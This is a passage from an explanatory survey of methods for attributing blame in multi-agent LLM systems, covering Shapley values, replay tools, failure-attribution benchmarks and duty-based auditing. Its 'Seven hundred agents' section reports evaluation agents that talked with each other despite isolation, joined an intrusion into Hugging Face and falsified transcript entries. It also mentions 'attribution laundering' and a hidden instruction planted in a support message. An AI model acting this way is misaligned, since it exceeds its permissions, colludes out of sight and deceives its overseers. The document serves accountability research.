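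Under the fresh-draw baseline, the split also depends on whether copies that always err together count as one agent or two. Counting them as two gives K 33,000 dollars and the research agents 48,000 in total. But this includes cases in which one copy repeats its mistake and the other gets a fresh draw, which can't happen if they always agree. Treating the model as a single player gives it 54,000 dollars and K 27,000. Both calculations leave 9,000 dollars of the loss unassigned.

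Changing the unit can change who is held responsible for the loss. The makers of R1 and R2 may both have bought the model from a third company. They could also blame the customer for relying on one model twice. That argument fails in this chain because R1's false report would have triggered the payment even if R2 had used a better model. It would be a good argument if the program had required two matching reports, because the second report would then have been meant as an independent check.

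### Tests that remove one agent at a time

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* shows that leave-one-out handles duplicated agents badly. Its main experiment compared several methods with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents working on separate parts. Leave-one-out had a rank correlation of 0.575 with the Shapley values and an average total error of 15.08 points per question. When every agent had an identical clone, the correlation fell to zero and the error rose to 21.18 points.

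The result follows almost entirely from the set-up. Removing an agent changes nothing if its clone gives the same answer, so every agent's leave-one-out score is zero. In the paper's simplest example, three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each has a Shapley value of 14/3 and a leave-one-out score of 0. The test demonstrates the flaw well, but it doesn't show how often real teams contain exact substitutes.

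In the paper's own method, a language model reads the record of a single run, traces which agents' statements supported each part of the answer, and calculates Shapley values from those links, without removing any agent. The paper reports the same scores for this method with and without clones (a correlation of 0.814 and an error of 6.61), so the comparison provides no separate evidence that the method copes with cloned agents.

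One of the method's reported mistakes involves this kind of redundancy. Two agents each attributed a patient's ulcers to leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, and either answer was enough to earn 7 points. The method counted only the first agent's answer and gave that agent all 7 points instead of 3.5, because it treated the second agent's wording as too definite for a marking rule that required a possibility. If R2's report were misread in this way, R2 would get no blame and R1 would get twice its share.

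The design described in *HANSARD* aims to catch agents that exploit such gaps. It uses the term *attribution laundering* for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single one makes a difference. To detect this, it compares the effect of suppressing every agent with the effects of suppressing them one at a time. Let e(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when a replay suppresses the agents in S. The *synergy residual* is

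residual = [e(all agents) − sum of e(each agent alone)] / e(all agents)

For the lost payment, suppressing R1, R2 or K alone changes nothing, while suppressing all three prevents the loss. The residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. If three agents had worked in sequence and the harm had needed all of them, the residual would be (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A high residual means that no maker can cite its own agent's zero as proof that the agents did no harm, though it doesn't identify which agent is to blame.

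However, the residual can easily miss redundancy. Suppose a coordinating agent passes on everything that R1 and R2 report. Suppressing the coordinator prevents the loss, so the coordinator's effect is 1 and the residual falls to 0, the same value as when one agent causes a harm by itself. *HANSARD* acknowledges that nobody has studied how the measure behaves when a system is partly redundant and partly serial, which probably describes most useful teams of agents.

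When a replay suppresses one agent, the design leaves the others "free to re-execute and compensate". This is the right choice for finding out what switching off an agent would achieve. If R2 is a standby, the company would have suffered the same loss with R1 switched off. But the replay then gives R1 an effect of zero, even though R1 sent the only false report.

*HANSARD* therefore includes a second test, based on the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, which counts R1 as a cause. The finding includes the number of agents whose inaction the investigator had to hold fixed, in this case one. This number is not the k in Chockler and Halpern's formula, which counts changes from what happened.

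The second test works for standbys but not for duplicates, because holding a duplicate to its recorded behavior leaves its false report in place. An investigator would have to suppress both duplicates together or rely on the residual.

The design also warns operators in real time when a consequential action is pending and no single agent lies on every path from the inputs to that action. Companies often build systems this way so that one breakdown doesn't stop the work. *HANSARD* acknowledges that a badly set threshold would either flood operators with warnings or never trigger one. The paper proposes the architecture but reports no tests of the residual or the warning.

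### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

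If any one of the 700 agents would have been enough, none would be a but-for cause, and each agent's degree of responsibility and Shapley share would both be 1/700. That assumption is probably wrong, because Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone. The agents also weren't interchangeable, since a few coordinated the attack and assigned work to others.

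It is also unclear whether any coordinator was essential. One influential agent on the board, which was not among the attack's main coordinators, sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. It had taken over the work of an earlier agent that had the same task and a smaller remaining budget. If agents could take over each other's work this way, removing a coordinator might have achieved little.

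Something close to a removal test happened by accident. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including every main coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity in the attack dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stoppage and partly to the attack's failure to produce what the agents wanted. Because so many agents stopped together, the episode can't show what would have happened if only the coordinators had stopped.

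The model may be a better unit of blame than the individual agent. About 95 percent of the participants were instances of one internal research model. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, which suggests that they shared a disposition to join. But they were also in similar circumstances. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the investigators think this drove them to look for ways to cheat.

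To separate the model's contribution from that of the tasks, an investigator would give the same model solvable tasks and a different model the impossible ones. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

With so many participants, the result also depends on which ones a study examines. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* divided the attention that a topic received on the social network Bluesky among 1.67 million users. The tenth of users with the most followers accounted for 24 percent of that attention. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, the same tier accounted for 48 percent. Random samples of 100 didn't reproduce the full result either, because they attributed too little of the attention to the top 1 percent.

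The Hugging Face investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received a much broader set and estimate that the agents in it produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

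## Replaying agent runs under different baselines

The Hugging Face investigators could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't run the main model to see what it would have done in other circumstances. An investigator who can run the model can use *replay*, which means restoring the situation just before one step of a recorded run, changing one thing, letting the agents continue, and checking whether the harm still happens.

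### From a log to a counterfactual

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool for doing this. For each step, the recording has to include everything the model received (its instructions, the tools it could use and all earlier messages), the action it took and the result. The investigator also writes a rule for scoring outcomes. For the lost payment, the score could be 1 if the money reaches the thief and 0 otherwise.

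The tool can change a run by drawing an action again from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing the result of a tool call, editing the message history, or swapping in a different model from a given step on. These changes cover most of the baselines for K. Drawing K's decision again gives the fresh-draw baseline, forcing an objection gives the duty baseline, and swapping in a typical checker gives the replacement baseline.

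One replay is weak evidence, because the same model can respond differently each time. K passes half of all false numbers, so if an investigator reruns its decision once, there is an even chance that the money is saved. The investigator therefore repeats the replay many times and compares the share of runs that end in a loss with what happened. The estimated share will usually be within about 22 percentage points of the true 50 percent with 20 replays, and within about 3 with 1,000.

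### The earliest correctable error

Most research on failures in agent teams uses a correct-action baseline. It comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) spells out the definition behind those labels. The test keeps everything before a step unchanged, replaces the step's action with a feasible correct one, and reruns the team from there. If the task now succeeds, the step was a *decisive error*. The earliest decisive error counts as the root cause.

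*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark in which a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out of the comparison, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16, because the table was right and the final answer only repeated the faulty count.

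For the lost payment, K's approval is the only decisive error and also the only but-for cause under the duty baseline. If R1 had been the only research agent, its report and K's approval would both be decisive, and the rule would blame R1 because its report came first. Adding a second research agent that makes the same mistake therefore moves all the blame from R1 to K. The definition is the but-for test with a tie-breaker, so it has the same problem with redundant agents.

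It is also unclear how good the replacement action should be. Deng and colleagues look for an *erroneous* step whose correction would have worked, which is close to the duty baseline. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead imagine an ideal action. Suppose the coordinating agent could have saved the 90,000 dollars by starting the job with a request for a human to confirm the supplier's account. Under this baseline, the coordinator's opening step is decisive, even though the coordinator did nothing wrong. An ideal opening step could rescue almost any run, so the "earliest" rule needs a standard for what counts as an error.

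Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, where success depends on the final state of a database. They looked for the first change an agent made that made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task. By convention, the label for these failures goes to the point where the agent stopped.

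Such conventions can make a method look better than it is. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a rule that always blames the last step matched the labels 67 to 96 percent of the time, but it did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay.

### Judging a run without replaying it

A decisive error is defined in terms of a replay, but most methods for finding one don't replay the run. They use a language model to pick out an agent and a step from the transcript. Xia, Gao and colleagues state that their judge reasons about the corrected run but does not execute it. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines sampled Shapley values with an estimate of whether the task would have succeeded if an agent had performed normally. The estimate comes from a simulation that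 uses a causal model of the logs.

Current models are much better at identifying the agent responsible for a failure than the step where the decisive error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on Who&When by asking them directly. On the longer, hand-crafted runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82 percent of the time but the right step only 36 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best step score on those runs, 39 percent, and GPT-5.6 Terra had the best on the shorter, automatically generated runs, 52 percent.

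Specialised methods do somewhat better. Deng and colleagues' system traces which steps used information from which others. It found the right agent in 72 percent of all the runs and the right step in 53 percent, while the best of seven rival methods using the same model found the right step in 43.5 percent. Zheng and colleagues found that models' poor results come partly from how they answer. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of one small model, Qwen 7B, found the failing step in 48 percent of the automatically generated runs, while the model itself found it in at most 14 percent when asked.

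Naming the right agent isn't enough for assigning blame, because the judge can be right by accident. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 60 percent of the hand-crafted runs and the right step in 7 percent. If a judge blames K for the wrong message, K's maker can refute the accusation even though K was at fault, and an engineer who relies on the judge will fix the wrong thing.

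A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, creates labeled failures by replaying a successful agent run exactly up to some step, injecting an error there and letting the run fail. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. Scores are higher on this benchmark. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 67 percent of 128 cases. Deng and colleagues' system reached 80 percent on 300 text cases, and a method that Jin and colleagues trained on part of the benchmark reached 91 percent on the remaining text cases.

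However, the injected errors may be too easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the reasoning from one step at a time. It identified the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning. Since it never compared steps, it can't have determined what each one led to. The benchmark also plants only one error in each run, so a high score is weak evidence that a method could handle two agents making the same mistake.

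### When redrawing one step redraws the rest

Shah's tool finds the cause of a failure by using the agent's own policy as the baseline. Suppose a customer-support agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the earlier decision, so the tool is meant to identify the decision as the cause.

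For each step, the tool keeps the earlier actions as they were, draws a new action at that step, and runs the agent forward many times. This also redraws every later step, so an early step that doesn't matter can seem important because a later, important step came out differently.

The lost payment shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the log lists R1's report first, then R2's, then K's approval. As before, each research agent reports the thief's account 20 percent of the time, and K approves half of all false numbers.

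| Step redrawn | Fall in chance of loss if later steps are redrawn too | Fall in chance of loss if later steps stay as recorded |
|---|---|---|
| R1's report | 0.82 | 0 |
| R2's report | 0.50 | 0 |
| K's approval | 0.50 | 0.50 |

R2's score of 0.50 in the middle column comes entirely from K's second chance, since R1's report was already enough to trigger the payment.

Shah's remedy is to blame the latest step that still has a measurable effect, which is the last point at which a new decision could have rescued the run. In the refund example, redrawing the confirmation message changes nothing because the money has already gone, so the rule blames an earlier step. Shah tested the rule on a synthetic three-step program in which the middle step determined the outcome, and it correctly blamed that step.

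Shah's rule tends to blame whichever agent had the last chance to prevent the harm. If R1 had been the only research agent, the decisive-error definition would blame R1 for the run because it picks the earliest step that mattered, while Shah's rule would blame K because it picks the latest. A worthless checker escapes blame whenever the baseline is its own policy. If K passed every false number, for example, redrawing its decision would have no effect, and Shah's rule would blame R1 instead.

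The number of replays can also change which agent gets the blame. Suppose K catches only 5 percent of false numbers. In 20 replays, K would save the money about once, which is usually too few times for the tool to detect an effect, so R1 would get the blame. In 200 replays, K would save the money about ten times, and the blame would move to K.

### Estimating Shapley shares from samples

Looking for a single step to blame doesn't work well when several steps cause a failure together, so Shah's tool also estimates Shapley values for the steps. Here v(S) is the chance of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the tool redraws all the others. The tool starts with every step redrawn, restores the recorded actions one at a time in a random order, and measures how much each raises the chance of failure. It averages these increases over many random orders to estimate each step's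 Shapley value.

Sampling saves work but adds error. K's exact share of the lost payment under the duty baseline is 60,000 dollars, but an estimate from 100 random orders would usually fall between about 51,700 and 68,300 dollars. Shah reduces this error by also using each order in reverse. If K comes first in one order, it adds nothing, but in the reverse it comes last and adds the whole loss, so the two partly balance. With 50 such pairs, the usual range narrows to about 54,100 to 65,900 dollars.

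The same group of steps can come up in several orders. Shah's tool reruns the group each time instead of reusing the first estimate, because reuse would make the blame shares look more certain than they are.

Shah tested the estimator on a synthetic three-step program that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. They added up to 0.909, and the correct total is 0.91. The total is below 1 because each of the two steps still goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the tool redraws both, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the failures would have happened anyway. Redrawing either step while holding the other fixed prevents 70 percent of the failures, so adding the two effects would give 1.4.

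This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, since a test with a known answer is more convincing than a plausible explanation of a real failure. But a three-step program doesn't raise most of the problems of replaying a real team's run, such as tools that behave differently the second time.

### Four ways to alter an agent

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, ran a much larger experiment on how the choice of baseline affects scores for language-model agents. They compared four interventions:

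- *Removal* takes the agent out of the team.
- *Imagined removal* asks a language model to predict how the team would do without the agent.
- *Model replacement* keeps the agent's role, instructions and tools but runs it on a different model. The team used GPT-5.4, and the replacement was GPT-OSS-120B.
- *Prompt optimization* keeps the model and gives the agent instructions that an automatic process has improved.

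The teams worked on four benchmarks: crafting objects in a game like Minecraft (PlanCraft), office tasks (WorkBench), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers and was organized in one of four ways. In independent teams, the workers didn't communicate. In decentralized teams, they shared findings with one another. In centralized teams, they communicated only with an orchestrator, an extra agent that assigned the work and wrote the final answer. Hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct links between workers.

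Lu and colleagues use S for the set of agents they alter, whereas S in v(S) here is the set of agents who still act as they did. If they alter only K, their S contains K and ours contains R1 and R2. The Shapley values agree if we count a smaller loss as an improvement, because a game and its dual give each agent the same share.

They measured how evenly the Shapley scores were spread across agents, from 0, where a single agent accounts for everything, to 1, where all the agents matter equally. The table gives the results for PlanCraft and the average number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) each method used.

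| Intervention | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 2.17 million |
| Imagined removal | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.41 million |
| Model replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 | 1.51 million |
| Prompt optimization | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 | 8.13 million |

In centralized teams, the removal baseline assigns much of the blame to the orchestrator because the team can't work without it. Replacing the orchestrator's model keeps the team intact, and the scores are then nearly equal. In decentralized teams, however, model replacement gives the most concentrated scores of all. An investigator therefore can't predict from the baseline alone whether blame will fall mainly on one agent or be spread across the team.

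Imagined removal takes little compute but is unreliable. Its predictions disagreed with what happened after real removal in 30 to 52 percent of PlanCraft cases, usually because the judge predicted that the team would succeed and it failed. GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, was no better than GPT-5-mini. For centralized teams, predicting the average result for every group would have been more accurate than using any of the judges. This is a serious problem for methods that use only transcripts. To predict what would happen without K, for example, a judge needs the information that the payment program pays unless it receives an objection, which may not appear in the agents' messages.

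### When one removal at a time is enough

Computing Shapley values requires running many groups of agents, so Lu and colleagues checked whether leave-one-out ranks the agents similarly. Averaged over the benchmarks and team structures, the rank correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

Some of this agreement comes from indispensable agents. In the programming team, only one agent could edit the solution, so any method would detect the effect of removing it. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always present, the correlation for the other agents fell by 0.113 on average.

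On WorkBench, where two agents had the same customer-records and email role, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50. This is because leave-one-out misses agents that can cover for each other, just as it misses R1 and R2 under the duty baseline. Leave-one-out is therefore a reasonable shortcut for a team without duplicates, but it works poorly in the cases that are hardest to judge.

The experiment also supports choosing the baseline that matches the change someone plans to make. Lu and colleagues improved the instructions of one agent per team and compared ways of choosing that agent. The average success rate was 44.2 percent when they used Shapley scores based on removing agents, as *HiveMind* does. When they based the scores on improving agents' instructions instead, the rate was 48.0 percent with leave-one-out and 49.1 percent with Shapley values. An agent can be indispensable and already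 work well, in which case removing it does great damage but improving its instructions achieves little.

Whether an agent's model appears to help or hurt the team also depends on the outcome measured. In a simulated team of medical consultants, replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's score on medical ethics questions by 0.06. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered both scores.

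These scores are averages over 100 tasks per benchmark, so a company can use them to see which agents usually matter, but not which agent caused a particular loss. A checker that prevents many failures overall could still be the reason this $90,000 went to a thief.

### Losses that no agent caused

Most replay methods change only what agents do, so they can't find causes elsewhere in the system. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studies payment agents that depend on messages from a payment processor, a ledger, an accounting system and a bank. In the simulation, these messages can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all.

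In one case, a customer paid for a $24.99 order, but the message confirming the payment never reached the processor. The agent kept checking, saw no confirmation and passed the case to someone else, which cost the merchant $28. According to a replay that changed only the agent's actions, the agent should have shipped the goods at the start. That would have avoided the loss, but the agent had no evidence then that the customer had paid.

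Sharma therefore adds a baseline for the infrastructure, in which every message arrives as it should, and splits the loss into three parts:

loss = (actual loss − loss with all messages repaired) + (loss with all messages repaired − loss of the best policy with all messages repaired) + loss of the best policy with all messages repaired

The first bracket is the effect of the infrastructure, the second is the effect of the agent's policy, and the last term is what even the best available policy would have lost. In the example, the agent would have lost nothing if all the messages had arrived, so the infrastructure accounts for the full 28 dollars. Shapley values split this equally between the missing confirmation and a bank message that arrived out of order, because fixing either one would have prevented the loss.

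Over 365 simulated cases in which Sharma planted infrastructure faults, the agent-only method wrongly charged $114,383.40 to the agents. Its model contained no messages to blame, so it could not have been right, and the amount mostly reflects how Sharma built the cases. The results are more useful for 70 cases with two faults, either of which was enough to cause the loss. In these cases, repairing one message at a time never found the cause, but searching for the smallest set of repairs that removed the loss always did.

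In a separate comparison, that search needed an average of 2.3 replays per case, while calculating Shapley values needed 280.1. The company could use the search to find what to fix, and calculate Shapley values only if it had to divide a bill.

Sharma tested simple programs that always behave the same way, so it is unclear how well the method would work for language models. The division also depends on which policy counts as the best available. If someone discovered a better one, part of the loss now considered unavoidable would become the agent's responsibility. The infrastructure's share of the loss can also be negative. For example, one policy shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and lost messages sometimes kept it from shipping too soon.

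A similar mistake could occur with K. Suppose K objected to the false account number, but the objection never reached the payment program. An investigator replays K's step on a test system with a working connection, and whenever K objects again, the money stays safe. K's step then seems decisive, although K did its job the first time. The investigator could catch the mistake by first replaying the run without changing anything. If the money stays safe in that replay too, the test system must differ from the real one in a way that affects the outcome.

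### Checking the replay itself

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for researchers who claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. Under this standard, they would restore the system to its state partway through the run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They would also report a *replay certificate*, which measures how closely the restored system matches the original when nothing is changed. Researchers could meet the standard without replaying every case by using a method that others had already checked against replays.

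They describe four ways to change the history: correcting past errors, inserting an error, replacing the history with neutral text of the same length, or keeping the words but attributing them to a different source. An investigator could use the last one to test whether K approved a number because it came from a research agent. The investigator would change only the sender, so that the same number came from an email, and see whether K questioned it.

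However, editing the message history doesn't undo the effects of actions already taken. If an investigator corrects the account number in K's messages after the program has paid, K will see the right number, but the thief will still have the money. To learn what would have happened if the report had been correct, the investigator has to restore the run to a point before the payment, or change both the history and the bank balance.

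Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show that a restored state can look right and still be wrong. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one several times, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files didn't record the random-number generator's position, so all the copies restarted it at the same wrong point. Once the files included the position, every copy matched the original run.

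The final results were the same in all 24 states, so this experiment doesn't show that the error would change who gets blamed. But it could in a case like K's. If the tool for opening contracts failed in the original run and worked in every replay, K would look careless even though it had never been able to read the contract.

Exact replay may not be possible for models that run on a company's servers. Shah notes that their output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the calculations depend on how many requests the server handles together. When exact replay isn't possible, Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask the investigator to show that the restored and original systems produce similar results over many runs. They found no earlier method that reported the measurement its claims required. Shah's tool is designed to report how often a replayed action matches the recorded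 one, but the paper doesn't give that rate.

### Cost and side effects

Replay takes more time and money than reading a transcript. On hand-crafted runs from Who&When, Xia, Gao and colleagues' judge took 315 seconds and cost $0.148, including training. AgenTracer, which uses replay, took 6,752 seconds and cost $3.204. The difference matters to a company that checks thousands of minor failures a day, but not to one trying to recover $90,000. Long runs with many agents are a harder case, because a Shapley calculation may need dozens of full runs for each group of agents.

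Xia, Gao and colleagues also argue that replay can give unstable results, because changing one step often changes later messages, tool results and how the agents coordinate. This is a good reason to report a range instead of a single number, but not to prefer a judge that only reads the transcript, since that judge has to predict the same changes without seeing them happen.

Tools with real effects are a more serious obstacle. Replaying the lost payment with a live bank connection could send another 90,000 dollars to the thief. Shah leaves such tools out and uses simulated ones that give reproducible results. But a simulated tool can repeat its recorded answers only while the agents make the same requests, and a replay is meant to show whether they would act differently.

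For example, if K phones the supplier in a replay, the log contains no answer to that call. Someone has to decide whether K reaches the supplier or the thief, which determines whether the money is safe. If K opens the signed contract instead, the investigator can give it the file that was available during the original run.

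## Separating causal involvement from breach of duty

Replay can show that the 90,000 dollars would have been safe if K had objected, but not that K should have objected. An investigator can first work out which agents caused the loss, then ask which of them did something wrong. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes psychological theories that make a similar separation. In these theories, blame for unintended harm depends on whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and was able to.

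*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) took this approach to security protocols. It first finds the programs whose departures from the protocol caused a violation, and then excuses any that were necessary for the violation but not blameworthy. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) follows the same order for teams of AI agents and robots.

### From signed messages to a verdict

Audita first builds a record in which each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it intends. The system regularly seals the messages so that anyone can detect a later change or deletion. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable without trustworthy records of this kind. A signature proves who wrote a message but doesn't prove that the message is true.

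Next, Audita checks whether each message's intended effect happened and contributed to the harm. If the program had already paid on R1's report when R2's arrived, Audita would exclude R2's report at this step, before considering any counterfactual.

Audita then grades the remaining acts with the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition. For the lost payment, this gives the same degrees of responsibility as before, 1 for K and 1/2 for each research agent. Audita replays the run with each proposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin. Where exact replay isn't possible, it replays the run repeatedly and reports a range.

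Audita considers fault only in the last step, when it compares each agent's conduct with a register of duties. An agent is *culpable* if it broke a duty and its degree of responsibility is above zero. Suppose the register requires research agents to act on fraud warnings and K to compare every number with the contract. The table shows the verdicts if a perfect forgery fooled R1 and R2 ignored a warning.

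| Agent | Degree of responsibility | Broke a duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1/2 | No | Involved but not culpable |
| R2 | 1/2 | Yes | Culpable |
| R2, if its report came after the payment | 0 | Yes | Broke a duty but did not cause the loss |
| K | 1 | Yes | Culpable |

This is a clear improvement on a single score. Shapley shares treat R1 and R2 identically, and they still give R2 part of the blame when its report comes too late to matter.

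But the two questions are not completely separate. Audita includes a missing message in its causal model only if the register required an agent to send it, so, as with the NESS test, K's silence counts as a cause only because K had a duty to object.

### Tests on arithmetic problems

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school-level arithmetic problems. A planner set up each problem, three solvers worked on it in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers injected faults into three sets of 480 runs and measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the correct one, with 0 meaning exact agreement.

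A language-model judge that named a single culprit, using the format from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, had an error of 0.589. The error was 0.408 for a method that changes one step at a time and 0.223 for Shapley values. Audita's error was 0.170 when it could see the correct answers to the problems and 0.159 when it couldn't. A company could deploy only the version that doesn't see the answers, since nobody has an answer key for real work.

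In the three sets, 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 harmful runs had joint causes. Du and Chen give the range as 95 to 98 percent, but 43 of 47 is 91 percent. Usually a solver made a mistake and the aggregator broke the rule that would have kept it out of the final answer. A method that names only the solver misses the aggregator, just as a method that names only R2 would miss K. But the aggregator counts as a joint cause because Du and Chen gave it a duty that would have prevented the error if followed, so the number of joint causes depends on how they designed the team as well as how the agents behaved.

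The same caution applies to the error scores. The "correct" division of blame follows Du and Chen's own concept of responsibility, under which an agent that broke no duty isn't culpable. A method that uses a different concept therefore scores badly even if it does its own calculation perfectly. This also explains why giving Audita the answer key didn't help. With the key, it blamed solvers that had followed every duty but got the wrong answer, and those solvers aren't culpable under the ground truth.

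When Du and Chen removed the duty step, Audita's error rose to 0.408, no better than changing one step at a time. Audita also did not always beat Shapley values. With the smallest model they tested, the error was 0.041 for Shapley and 0.111 for Audita.

### Staged accidents

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility where several robots work near people. The table gives the errors for four types of incident:

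- *Redundancy*: two agents each send a command that is enough to cause the accident.
- *Inert twin*: the written messages are the same, but a lock stops the second command from taking effect.
- *Preemption*: a supervisor stops a dangerous command, and a later command causes the accident.
- *Omission*: a supervisor fails to send a required order to halt.

| Method | Redundancy | Inert twin | Preemption | Omission |
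|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Changing one step at a time | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 |
| Audita without duties | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Audita | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Audita's perfect scores show that it applies its definitions of responsibility and duty correctly, but not that those definitions are the right ones. Du and Chen calculated the correct answers with a separate program that used the same definitions.

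Shapley's score for redundancy shows how much it matters to separate causal involvement from breach of duty. In the basic version of this case, two planners each send an unsafe command, a dispatcher passes the commands on and a robot carries them out. If the baseline is an agent's absence, the accident requires the dispatcher and the robot but only one of the planners, so the Shapley shares are 5/12 each for the dispatcher and the robot and 1/12 for each planner. Five sixths of the blame therefore falls on two agents who are blameless in the ground truth, which matches the reported error of 0.833.

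If the baseline were duty-compliant conduct, the dispatcher and the robot would add nothing to the harm, because they did their jobs. Each planner's share would be 1/2, and the error would be zero. The weakness in this case is therefore the baseline, not Shapley's formula. Ma and colleagues, whose work Du and Chen cite for their Shapley comparison, partly fix this by multiplying each agent's Shapley value by the simulated gain from that agent performing normally.

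CulpaBench draws on 42 public records of robot accidents, none of which involved redundancy. When several things had gone wrong, each was necessary for the accident. Cases like R1 and R2 may be rare in factories, but they are probably more common in teams of software agents, where it is easy to run another copy.

The records included seven accidents in which a machine started unexpectedly during maintenance. Du and Chen simulated 74 accidents of this kind after they finished building Audita. In each simulation, an agent failed to order a halt before a worker entered, and every command the agents sent was proper. Audita blamed only the missing halt. The one-step method always blamed the innocent agent that had moved the machine. Language-model judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100 percent of runs, unless the prompt listed the agent that failed to order the halt as a candidate.

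### Accidents with no culprit

In 300 further incidents, an outside event caused the accident and no agent was at fault. Audita blamed no agent in these cases, but the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed the answer "NONE". This is a serious failing in an investigator, though the judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, which is far behind current models.

Other evidence suggests that the wording of the question matters a great deal. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain in which a language model audited reports from six agents. In 7,996 runs with no defect and no complaint from any agent, the auditor accused nobody. But when an earlier version of the prompt said there was a defect, the auditor accepted this in 62 percent of such runs for one set of agents and 83 percent for another. Du and Chen's judges had a real accident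 to explain, which may have led them to assume that someone was to blame.

The agents also easily misled Arslan's auditor. When there was no defect but an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34 percent of runs for one set of agents and 63 percent for the other. In runs with a defect, Arslan deleted the line in which each agent said where it thought the fault began. For one set of agents, the auditor's accuracy then rose from 4 to 45 percent when the agents' suspicions were wrong, and fell from 71 to 56 percent when they were right.

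Audita's duty step excludes such accusations. It uses only an agent's own messages, any required messages it failed to send, and the information it had. So if R2 reported that K never opened the contract, that statement would not count as evidence against K. Arslan's results suggest that this is a sensible way to protect innocent agents, but that it sometimes excludes a correct accusation.

### Changing only the duty

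In the experiment that matters most for choosing a baseline, Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the duty standard. The degrees of responsibility stayed the same, but the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 percent of cases. That percentage depends on which standards they compared, so it isn't a general rate. Still, it shows that two investigators who agree completely about what caused a harm can disagree in most cases about who was at fault.

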